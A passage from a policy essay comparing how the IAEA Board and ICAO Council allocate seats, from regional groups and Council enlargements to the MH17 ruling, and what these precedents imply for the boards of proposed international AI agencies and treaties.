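| Far East | Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan, Laos |
| Middle East and South Asia | Bahrain, Nepal, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan |
| Eastern Europe | Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
| Western Europe | Israel |

Existing members of a group have a reason to hesitate over admitting most of these states, because they would have to wait longer for a seat. The 1997 list has eight countries in South East Asia and the Pacific. Australia has a designated seat, so the other seven share the area's one guaranteed elected seat. With two-year terms, each can expect to hold it once every 14 years. Seven more members would lengthen the wait to 28 years. States in the area can also win a floating seat, but the newcomers would compete for that too.

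In September 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to show "appropriate flexibility", but the resolution did not oblige them to admit any state. A note from November 2024, when Argentina chaired the Group of Friends, suggested putting more pressure on the groups. A group that had left an application unanswered would give up one of its elected seats, once, to an arealess state. Neither this idea nor the proposed placements won enough support. In March 2026 the South East Asia and Pacific group told the Board that it was committed to established practice but not opposed to "thoughtful and constructive reform" (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Restoration of Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States*, 2026). It wanted a solution by consensus, which would again allow a few states to block one.

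Kazakhstan got further by threatening a contested election. It had been trying to join a group for about thirty years. A designated seat does not require admission to a group, and the Board could in theory have given Kazakhstan one partly because it is the world's largest producer of uranium, but never did. Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan announced that it would run for the Far East's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was.

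Diplomats negotiated a compromise on the floor of the conference hall. The Philippines took the seat, and the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision on its own name, possibly so that any government that wanted to keep it out would have to say so. No member objected, and Kazakhstan joined the group. Geography evidently matters less than finding a group that will agree, since the chairman's 1997 list had placed Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia, and the Group of Friends had placed it in Eastern Europe.

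In September 2026, twelve states still belonged to no area. VCDNP treats this as a separate problem from the old dispute over how many seats each area should have. Giving an area more seats does not help a state that belongs to none. Most of the twelve have not accepted the 1999 amendment, which weakens their case when they ask others to accept it. Even if all twelve accepted it now, the total number of acceptances could not rise above 80, based on the 2025 count.

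### ICAO's path from 21 seats to 40

ICAO has enlarged its Council five times. The table shows how the seats were divided among the parts of the Council after each enlargement, using dates and figures from the paper ICAO prepared for the November 2026 election.

| Council seats | Amendment adopted | Time until it entered into force | Part I | Part II | Part III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Original text | – | 8 | 7 | 6 |
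| 27 | 1961 | In force by the 1962 election | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | March 1971 | 1 year 10 months | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 33 | October 1974 | 5 years 4 months | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 36 | October 1990 | 12 years 1 month | 11 (from 2004) | 12 | 13 |
| 40 | October 2016 | 9 years 8 months | 10 | 12 | 18 |

Twelve of the 19 seats added since 1947 have gone to geographic representation (Part III), five to providers of air navigation facilities (Part II) and only two to the states of chief importance (Part I). Part I would have gained a third seat if Russia had not lost its place.

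ICAO's paper does not name the governments that asked for more seats, but its lists of candidates suggest that the demand came from newly independent states. In 1950 only 20 states stood for the 21 seats. Until 1959 the only African candidates were Egypt and South Africa. In 1962, the first election with 27 seats, Congo (Brazzaville), the Malagasy Republic, Nigeria and Tunisia all stood in Part III, where twelve candidates competed for nine places. Newly independent states also changed the politics of the IAEA Board at that time.

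The official reasons for the latest enlargement of the ICAO Council were the growth in ICAO's membership and the increasing importance of air transport to many national economies. They appear in the standard ratification package that the Government of Indonesia (2018) attached to its regulation on the amendment. On 12 June 2026, Ecuador supplied the last ratification needed, according to ICAO. In November's election for the four new seats, Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110. allAfrica counts eight African states on the Council besides Ethiopia. About 21% of ICAO's members now have a seat, a slightly larger share than at the IAEA.

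### Why ICAO finished and the IAEA did not

The two agencies were about equally slow to amend their seat rules until the 1990s. IAEA members took about 16 months to bring the 1961 amendment into force, two years and eight months for the 1970 amendment, and more than five years for the 1984 amendment. ICAO took about as long in the same decades, and its 1990 amendment took longer than any IAEA amendment that has entered into force. Since then, ICAO has completed two enlargements, while the IAEA's only attempt has been pending for 27 years.

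ICAO's fixed number of ratifications explains part of this. In 1990, when ICAO had 162 members, the Assembly set the number at 108. By 2002 ICAO had 188 members, and the IAEA's rule would have required 126 ratifications. The fixed number helped only slightly with the latest amendment, for which the Assembly required 128 ratifications in 2016 and the IAEA's rule would have required 129. Verdragenbank's *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 50(a)*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Antigua and Barbuda ratified on 2 July 2026, so the 129th ratification came within three weeks of the 128th.

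Fixing the required number of acceptances in 1999 would not have brought the IAEA's amendment into force either. The Agency had about 130 members that year, so two-thirds was about 87, and the 68 acceptances received by 2025 would still have been about 19 short.

The contents of the two amendments matter more. ICAO's 2016 protocol, in the text published by the UK government (2022), changes one word of the Convention, replacing "thirty-six" with "forty". It does not assign the new seats to particular states or regions, because the Assembly divides the Council into its three parts at each election. A government could ratify it in the hope of winning one of the four seats, as Indonesia eventually did. The IAEA's amendment assigns almost every seat to an area in advance, so governments can see who would gain and by how much, and many can see that they would gain very little.

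ICAO's rules have no equivalent of the IAEA's list of areas. Any member can stand for election in Part III without belonging to a regional group, as Israel did in 1962. Hostile neighbours can campaign against a candidate but cannot keep it off the ballot. ICAO could therefore enlarge its Council without first deciding which region Israel or Kazakhstan belongs to.

However, ICAO has postponed a lasting decision on who gets the four new seats. All four went to Part III, but only until 2028, and the Council stated that this would not determine its later recommendations. In 2028, the Assembly will have to divide all 40 seats among the three parts, and the states of chief importance can ask for some of the new ones.

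## Whether technical capability should earn a guaranteed seat

If the states of chief importance ask for more ICAO seats in 2028, they can use an argument with four premises, which would also defend the designated seats at the IAEA:

1. The body's decisions work only if the states that have the technology carry them out.
2. Those states will not join, or will not comply, unless they are sure of having influence.
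3. They bring knowledge that the body needs.
4. A guaranteed seat for them leaves other states enough protection.

If all four premises are true, the founders of a new body have good reason to guarantee seats to the leading states, whether or not those states deserve them. Belgium went further in 1956 when it claimed seats for uranium producers as a right. Such a right would hold even if the producers were going to supply their uranium anyway, but the four premises give no claim to a state that would join and comply without a seat.

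### Whose cooperation the decisions need

Suppose only four of 100 states can use a dangerous technique. Votes by the other 96 to limit it achieve nothing if the four ignore the limit, and add little if the four have already agreed on one among themselves. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, applied this logic fully. As Wasil and colleagues describe, only the two countries sat on the commission that oversaw it, and both had to agree to every decision.

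However, most IAEA and ICAO decisions depend on a much larger group of states. IAEA inspectors do most of their work in states without nuclear weapons, which have to open their plants and records to them. If the Board refers a case to the Security Council and the Council imposes sanctions, every UN member has to apply them at home. A neighbouring country with busy ports may then matter more to enforcement than a distant one with advanced reactors. A flight from Frankfurt to Singapore crosses several countries that build no airliners, and its passengers depend on air traffic controllers in each of them.

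A defender of reserved seats could reply that these are reasons to seat other states as well, as ICAO does in Part II for the countries that provide navigation facilities. That is fair, but the argument then becomes one for seating any state that has to act on the decisions, and a technical ranking will identify only some of those states.

### Whether leading states stay away without a seat

The claim that an assured seat affects whether leading states join can mean that none will join without one, or only that a seat makes joining more likely. A single leading state that joined without an assured seat would disprove the stronger claim, but no single case can disprove the weaker one.

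The League of Nations offers some of the best evidence that seats matter. Germany made a permanent seat on the League's Council a condition of joining in 1926, and got it. Brazil announced its withdrawal that June after failing to get one. But Germany and Japan, which both had permanent seats, announced in 1933 that they were leaving.

The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO for 26 years. In 1944 it said it was staying away from the Chicago conference because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, whose governments it considered hostile, were attending. It may also have wanted to protect its secrecy. A short newspaper item, Press' *May Join Air Organisation* (1967), reported that joining would require the Soviet Union to disclose details of its airline and airfields. Some members had wanted to keep a Council seat open for it in the 1940s, but a seat would not have removed either objection.

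Soviet membership of ICAO took effect on 14 November 1970, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971). The Soviet Union did not yet have a Council seat, and the Convention did not guarantee it one. Other governments may have given it private assurances, since the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council only four months later. But the new seats were not available until 1973, so the Soviet Union had to win its first seat in the contested election of 1971.

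China's absence from the IAEA began with a dispute over which government represented the country. VCDNP found that the question came up repeatedly in the 1956 working group, where Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union wanted to invite the People's Republic to the conference on the Statute. The government in Taiwan held China's membership until December 1971, when the Board recognised the People's Republic instead. Beijing waited another twelve years to join. It had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and would have been a strong candidate for designation, so the lack of a seat does not explain the delay well. By 1984 it was planning to build nuclear power stations with foreign help, which gave it a practical reason to join.

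The United States' designated seat on the IAEA Board gave it no control over the General Conference, where it had one vote among many. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, the Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States, which had held its seat for 25 years, walked out, suspended its participation in the agency and withheld part of its contribution. It returned in February 1983, after the Director General confirmed that Israel could participate fully.

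Russia stayed in ICAO after losing its Council seat in 2022, and its later actions suggest that it was not about to leave. It stood again in 2025, though not in November 2026, according to УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026). Two months before the November vote, it asked ICAO's secretary general to condemn what it called Ukrainian threats to civil aviation, as РАПСИ's *МИД РФ призвал ИКАО осудить террористические угрозы Украины гражданской авиации* (2026) reported. After the vote, its foreign ministry said it hoped the larger Council would be more professional and effective, according to RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026).

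| | Joined or stayed | Stayed out or walked away |
|---|---|---|
| **Seat assured or very likely** | Germany and the League, 1926 | China and the IAEA, 1971–83; United States and the IAEA, 1982–83; Germany and Japan and the League, 1933 |
| **No assured seat** | Soviet Union and ICAO, 1970; Russia and ICAO since 2022 | Brazil and the League, 1926; Soviet Union and ICAO, 1944–70 |

Every cell has an entry, so an assured seat is neither necessary nor sufficient. A handful of cases cannot show how much difference a seat makes on average. Founders tend to offer seats to the states they fear will stay away, which makes seats look less effective than they are. A fair test would compare leading states that were alike in every other way, and there are far too few of them.

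I would guess from these cases that a guaranteed seat does little to keep a state in an organisation it needs, and more to keep it in one it doesn't. Russia needs other countries to recognise its pilots' licences and its aircraft's certificates, which they do under the Chicago Convention. The other members could therefore refuse it a seat with little risk that it would leave. The Soviet Union of the 1950s had few flights to the West and could manage without ICAO. A new body that had little to offer the leading states would find it hard to refuse them seats.

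States that have influence over rules have not reliably followed them either. Russia was still on the ICAO Council in March 2022, when it allowed its airlines to register hundreds of leased aircraft in Russia that were still registered abroad. The Chicago Convention forbids such double registration. Russia had an equal say and a veto under New START, but Wasil and colleagues report that it stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran but left it in 2018.

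### Knowledge without a vote

IAEA governors may have to judge whether traces of enriched uranium fit a government's explanation, or whether an apparent shortage of nuclear material could be a measurement error. A country that runs enrichment plants has people who can answer such questions. It may also have intelligence that it will share only with a body it trusts. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the governing bodies of future AI institutions have strong technical expertise, so that they can track breakthroughs and anticipate risks.

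In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. When the case reached the International Court of Justice, one judge argued in a separate opinion (ICJ, 2020) that the Council's job in such disputes is to give authoritative rulings "based on its specialist expertise", and that it is not a judicial organ.

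A state can supply knowledge without having a vote. States nominate experts to ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, and the Council appoints them, while the IAEA employs its own inspectors and analysts. Neither agency requires governments to send a scientist or a pilot to its governing body, and many IAEA governors are career diplomats. The link between states and knowledge is even weaker in AI because, as Microsoft points out, the private sector is pioneering the technology.

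A governing body needs some technically strong members, because expert advice does little good if no member understands it or has a reason to listen. These members can change from year to year. Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands and Switzerland take turns on the IAEA Board, and nobody has suggested that the Board becomes less competent when one replaces another. The need for knowledge therefore justifies a minimum number of technically strong members, but not a guaranteed seat for each leading state.

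### Members that judge their own cases

The designated members are a minority on the IAEA Board, and the Part I states are a minority on the ICAO Council, so the other members can outvote a leading state in a case about its own conduct. In March 2022 the IAEA Board voted 26 to 2, with five abstentions, for a resolution deploring Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites. The Statute did not bar Russia from voting, but only China joined it in voting no.

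One member's influence may matter more when the Board acts without a vote. In 2004 South Korea, then an elected member of the Board, admitted that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium without reporting it. That November the Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the Security Council. The small quantities and South Korea's cooperation may fully explain this. Still, outsiders cannot be sure that its seat made no difference, and a rule requiring it to stand aside would have removed that doubt.

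Designated seats add a more lasting conflict of interest. Six of the thirteen designated members in 2025–26 (China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have nuclear weapons and no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Every year these six help decide whether other states have complied with inspections that the six don't accept for all their own nuclear material. Their interests may still match those of other states, most of which want to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But in votes on how intrusive inspections should be, the six can support a burden that will fall mainly on others.

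### The ruling on flight MH17

The Chicago Convention does require a state to stand aside in its own dispute, and the recent case over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 shows how the rule works in practice. On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile brought down the plane over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting pro-Russian rebels. All 298 people on board died, including 196 Dutch citizens, 43 Malaysians and 38 Australian citizens or residents, according to Global Issues' *UN aviation council finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight* (2025).

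Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022 over the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Convention, under which states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members added this article in 1984, after the Soviet Union, then a Council member, shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Russia stopped taking part in the proceedings in the summer of 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*.

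On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations. ICAO announced that the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states. The reasoned decision followed on 30 June.

Russia was not on the Council that year, but as a party to the case it could not have voted anyway. Of the other two parties, Australia had a seat but could not vote, and the Netherlands had no seat. A decision needs a majority of all 36 Council members, so 19 of the 35 members free to vote had to agree. If Russia had kept its seat, 19 of 34 would have had to agree. Its absence made the ruling slightly easier to reach, but this is unlikely to have mattered, since Gwara Media reports a "significant majority".

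The rule covers only the parties, but other members can also have an interest in the outcome. Malaysia was on the Council and could vote, although the aircraft belonged to its national airline and 43 of its citizens had died. Members that supported Ukraine in the war could also vote, as could those friendly to Russia. A court would probably have asked some of them to stand aside, but it is hard to see how a council of governments could exclude everyone with a political interest and still have enough voters.

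Russia says the Council acted from political motives. It also complained that the evidence came from an investigation led by "an interested party", the Netherlands, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025). In September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, which suspended the effect of the decision. In November 2026 Russia was still promising to expose the investigators' bias in court, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

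Much of the appeal concerns legal questions that technical knowledge of aviation does little to answer. Under Article 89, the Convention does not affect a state's freedom of action in war, and Russia argues that the Council therefore had no power to decide the case. The Council took a narrower view and held that Article 3 bis does not apply to military operations that comply with the law of armed conflict. In *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) argues that a state which starts a war illegally cannot use the war as an excuse. He concedes that the argument is harder to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia.

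Lawyers disagree about how impartial the Council has to be. *Fair Enough?* describes one camp that wants it to meet the standards of a court and another that sees it as a political body that sometimes acts in a quasi-judicial way. The second description is more accurate, but the first camp has a point about disputes like MH17. Finding that a state unlawfully killed 298 people is a judgment even if a political body makes it, and winning a seat through traffic or technology does not qualify a state to make that judgment.

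Barring parties to a dispute from voting can make it difficult or impossible for the ICAO Council to reach a decision. One dispute can involve many states, as when Russia brought a case after 2022 against 37 states that had closed their airspace to it or imposed aviation sanctions. The present Council has 40 members, and a decision needs 21 votes however many of them are parties. If ten members were parties, 21 of the other 30 would have to agree, and if twenty were parties, the Council could not decide at all. The IAEA could adopt a similar rule more safely, because its Board counts a majority only among the members that vote.

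### Delegates with shares and governments with airlines

Article 50(c) of the Chicago Convention addresses a more ordinary conflict of interest by barring a state's representative on the Council from being actively associated with the operation of an international air service or having a financial interest in one. A director of an international airline, for example, cannot represent a country on the Council and help write the rules for airlines.

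The rule applies to delegates but not to the governments that instruct them. Ethiopia, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are all on Thome's list of the 40 Council members, and public bodies in all four own or control large international airlines. Their delegates comply with the rule if they have no personal stake in an airline. When the Council discusses a standard that would raise airlines' costs, these governments have as much money at risk as any private shareholder.

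Extending the bar to governments would remove some of the states that know most about air transport. Capability-based seats generally have this problem, because a country that leads in a technology usually gains money or military strength from it. A body that wants such countries on its council has to accept some conflict of interest, though it can still require them to stand aside in particular cases.

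### Giving a say to everyone affected

India's 1956 warning about a new "colonial situation" came from a different idea, that the people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. A version appears in the sixth-century Code of the emperor Justinian, in a rule that what touches all of a ward's guardians alike needs the approval of all of them. Edward I of England borrowed the maxim in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to parliament.

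Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970). He thought that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. The principle is appealing because people usually know their own interests better than outsiders do, and decision-makers tend to overlook the costs that fall on people with no vote. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but less convincing than it first looks.

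The main difficulty with the all-affected principle is deciding who is affected. Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that somebody has to settle this before the vote, and by the principle's own logic the affected people should settle it, which requires already knowing who they are. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Robert Goodin, 2007) adds another problem. Who is affected depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. If a council is choosing between two flight routes, the people under the northern route are affected only if the council might choose it. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, covers everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For many subjects, that is nearly everyone in the world.

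Being affected by a decision may also be too weak a reason for a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will matter greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on it. Similarly, a country that wants its neighbour's reactor design is affected by the neighbour's refusal to share it, but this alone does not give the country a vote on whether the design is shared.

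Some philosophers prefer to give a say only to those who must obey a decision. This is easier to apply and would favour the states that must accept IAEA inspections. But it leaves out people who are harmed by an activity without being subject to the rules about it, such as those who live across the border from a badly run nuclear plant.

No council of 35 or 40 members can satisfy the all-affected principle if everyone affected has to take part directly. If they may choose representatives instead, ICAO meets the principle fairly well, because the whole membership elects the Council and especially affected states can join its discussions. The IAEA meets it less well, because its general membership does not choose the designated members and states that have not been assigned to an area cannot stand for election.

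The elected seats at the IAEA help a state without one only if its neighbours share its interests. Australia and New Zealand belong to the same area, but Australia exports uranium and New Zealand keeps nuclear-powered ships out of its ports. The principle is also about people, while both agencies give votes to states. India, with about 1.4 billion inhabitants, and Palau, with fewer than 20,000, each have one vote in the plenary.

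### A state with no technology and most of the harm

Suppose 30 states belong to a body that regulates rocket launches. Four of them launch rockets, and the spent stages fall mostly on a fifth state, which launches none. The council has nine seats. Four are reserved for the launching states, and the whole membership elects the other five. The council can move the launch route out to sea or stop all launches. The table gives the yearly gain or loss for each state.

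| Proposal | Harmed state | Each launching state | Each of the other 25 | All 30 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the route | +$3 billion | −$250 million | −$10 million | +$1.75 billion |
| Stop all launches | +$3.2 billion | −$3 billion | −$320 million | −$16.8 billion |

The first three premises do not support a seat for the harmed state. It does not have to carry out the decision, cannot threaten to withhold its technology, and has no special knowledge of rockets, though it knows better than anyone where the debris lands. Its case depends entirely on the promise that other states will have enough protection.

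An elected seat would not provide that protection. If every government votes for its own interest, a proposal to move the route would fail by 8 votes to 1, even with the harmed state on the council. Abolishing the reserved seats would not help either, because the full membership would reject the proposal by 29 votes to 1. Each government has one vote however much it has at stake, so 25 governments that would each lose a little can outvote one that would gain enormously.

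Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. In the example, the harmed state has $3 billion of the $4.25 billion at stake in moving the route, so it would have 71% of the votes and the proposal would pass. It would have only 14% of the votes on stopping all launches, so that proposal would fail. Both results seem right. But every government would have a reason to exaggerate its stakes, so somebody would have to check the figures. IAEA members could not agree how to weigh reactors against uranium mines, and putting a price on deaths, fear and lost farmland would be harder.

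A right to complain might help the harmed state more than a seat would. The Netherlands won its case against Russia without being on the ICAO Council, because any ICAO member can bring a dispute and the Convention already had a rule against attacking airliners. The state under the falling rockets could do the same only if the body had a rule against dropping debris on other countries. If adopting that rule required a two-thirds vote of the council, as adopting a standard does at ICAO, it would need six of the nine votes, and the four launching states could block it.

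## What proposals for AI bodies say about who sits

Most people who want an IAEA or an ICAO for AI are thinking of the agencies' inspections, audits and standards. Far fewer have specified who would sit on the new body's board, and they disagree about basics such as whether two states are enough and whether financial contributions should buy votes.

### What the comparisons borrow

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did much to popularise the nuclear comparison. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their models. They did not say which governments would run it. OpenAI called for an IAEA-like agency again in May 2026.

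Two longer papers appeared in the summer of 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, described four possible bodies. One of them would set safety standards and monitor compliance, and its models included the IAEA and ICAO. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues, drew more on ICAO, which audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to inspect airlines. The paper's proposed International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators met its standards. Other members could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

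Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would spread the benefits of the technology and check that states observe safeguards. Under a companion treaty, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

A country that failed an audit under either plan could lose the hardware it needs to train large models. That would be a harsher penalty than any the IAEA Board can impose on its own. If governments voted on certificates, those with a vote would have more power than IAEA governors do, so it would matter more which governments were chosen.

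Belfield thinks the agency could grow out of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. He lists institutes from ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union's AI Office, but none from China. If the network's members drafted the agency's rules, they could write them in their own favour, as the states that wrote the IAEA's formula were able to in 1956.

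Wasil and colleagues, unusually, draw a lesson for AI from the IAEA's seat rule itself, but they do not derive a formula from it.

### A council of two

The most detailed rules come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for training with more than 10²².

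The states that joined would form a coalition under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint the Director-General of a technical body that does the daily work. Its "proactive" decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto any decision by the technical body. The Council could invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

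The Director-General can lower the limit immediately, for example after learning of a new method that makes models dangerous at a tenth of the permitted scale. The old limit returns after thirty days unless the Council approves the change, and either the United States or China can block approval.

The commentary presents consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but consensus makes them just as hard to tighten, which may be the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues point out that better methods get more capability out of the same amount of computing, and they accept that some of this progress may continue even if the treaty bans the research behind it. If it does, a limit that nobody could agree to change would become less safe over time.

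They start with two states mainly because most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are a good argument for securing both countries' agreement, but they also imply that the halt would soon depend on many other states, which would have no vote on its terms. Scher and colleagues expect most of those states to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

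The proposal allows the Council to grow and anticipates that it may admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", but leaves the choice to negotiation and offers no technical test. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has as much leverage as almost anyone. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, the commentary suggests that it follow the treaty without signing, as it already does with the NPT, so it would have no seat.

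Each new member would also add a veto. If each member independently agreed to nine proposals in ten, a council of two would pass 81% of them, a council of five 59% and a council of ten 35%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the proposal would let only a few states block a change.

### Where the likeness to the IAEA Board fails

According to the commentary, the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The NPT has no board, so the reference must be to the IAEA's. The two bodies are alike mainly in that both oversee inspectors, appoint the head of the organisation and judge whether states have complied.

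Unlike the IAEA Statute, the draft treaty names its leading states, the United States and China, and its Council has no elected members. If another country overtook China in AI, it would still need China's consent to join the Council, and China would keep its seat. The draft is much closer to the Soviet proposal of 1955 for permanent seats than to the Statute.

The two bodies also treat their own members differently. IAEA governors can outvote any one member, as they did Russia in 2022. On a council that works by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that a ruling on another state's complaint is reactive, but the draft has no other voting rule for such a case.

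Inspections have the same problem. Any party may ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site where it suspects dangerous work, but every Council member must agree to it. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, while the United States and China together could give Brazil 24 hours to open a site in São Paulo.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 but reversed its most important rule. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 states on the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state under suspicion takes part in the decision. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so one government cannot protect itself.

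The chemical weapons council would also have been a useful model for allocating seats. The treaty divides its seats among regions and says that, as a rule, 16 of the 41 should go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, "as determined by internationally reported and published data". All member states elect the council for two-year terms. This combines a technical test like the IAEA's with an election like ICAO's, and because the test refers to published data, an excluded state has specific evidence to cite. Regional groups may also consider other factors, so the data alone do not always determine who gets a seat.

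The rules for amending the draft treaty differ even more from the IAEA's. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it. The commentary says that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the text requires the support of only two. The IAEA's much stricter procedure has held up the 1999 amendment for 27 years, and a treaty about AI may have to change much faster. Still, a government would take a large risk by joining a treaty that two others could rewrite without its consent.

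Leaving would be difficult too. The draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, whereas an IAEA member that dislikes an amendment may withdraw just by giving notice. Other states may still use force against a departing state if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

A third state admitted to the Council would get a veto, but not two rights that the draft gives by name to the original members, the United States and China. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in writing, every training run above the lower threshold, wherever it takes place. The technical body must also pass all its information to both governments.

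The draft restrains the two powers mainly by letting them watch each other. Both run their own verification, and any party may take "protective actions" against a project to build superintelligence, from sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. China could therefore respond to an American violation without winning a vote. Brazil would have the same legal right but could hardly use it against the United States.

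New START, which the commentary also cites, is a better precedent than the IAEA because it made two rivals responsible for checking on each other. But it bound only those two, while this draft would also bind every other country that joined. The two governments would at least pay for their privileges, since under the draft only members of the Executive Council would fund the coalition's regular budget.

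### Votes in proportion to investment

Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. He expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Governments that contributed such sums would want a say in how the money was spent. His plan leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so China would at first be outside the project.

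Intelsat, the organisation from the 1960s that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites, offers one way to divide the votes in a body for AI. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider how to design an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Earlier writers usually looked to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, and that Intelsat is a valuable additional model.

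Intelsat tied votes to investment. Under its interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 61% of the votes, which it exercised through a private company, Comsat. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. To pass, an important proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States therefore needed partners, but Britain and France were enough. The other members could pass nothing without the United States, because they had only 39% between them.

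The agreements also protected the American majority. States that joined later could receive no more than 17% of the total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room for them. The American share, initially 61%, could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

Other members wanted a more equal arrangement, and they got one when the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Each member's investment now depended on how much it used the satellites, and its votes depended on its investment, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. If Intelsat's board could not agree unanimously, it had two ways to take an important decision:

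- at least four governors in favour, with two-thirds of the votes between them; or
- all but three governors in favour, whatever their shares.

A governor with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone, but needed three others to block the second. On a board of 27, for example, 24 governors could outvote the United States and two of its allies. The United States had held an absolute veto nine years earlier, but could now block a decision only with the help of other governors. Small countries could pool their investments to qualify for a seat, and up to five regional groups could have one regardless of how much they had invested.

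Weighted voting worked at Intelsat partly because telephone traffic is easier to count than the contributions that the IAEA's founders tried to compare. Members of a joint AI project could count money or computing time fairly easily, but they would find it harder to agree on how much weight to give a partner's researchers or its willingness to stop a rival project at home.

The formula would also give the most votes to the countries that used the system most. That is reasonable for deciding how many satellites to buy, but less so for deciding whether a profitable model is too dangerous to release, because the heaviest users would lose the most from a delay and many of the people at risk would live elsewhere.

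Intelsat also did not bring in the Soviet Union, the main rival of its largest member, the United States. In 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies founded Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote. Having two satellite networks posed little danger, but two rival projects to build AGI would have a reason to race.

### Organisations open to every state

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven recent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the entry rules of fifteen AI agreements, initiatives and institutions:

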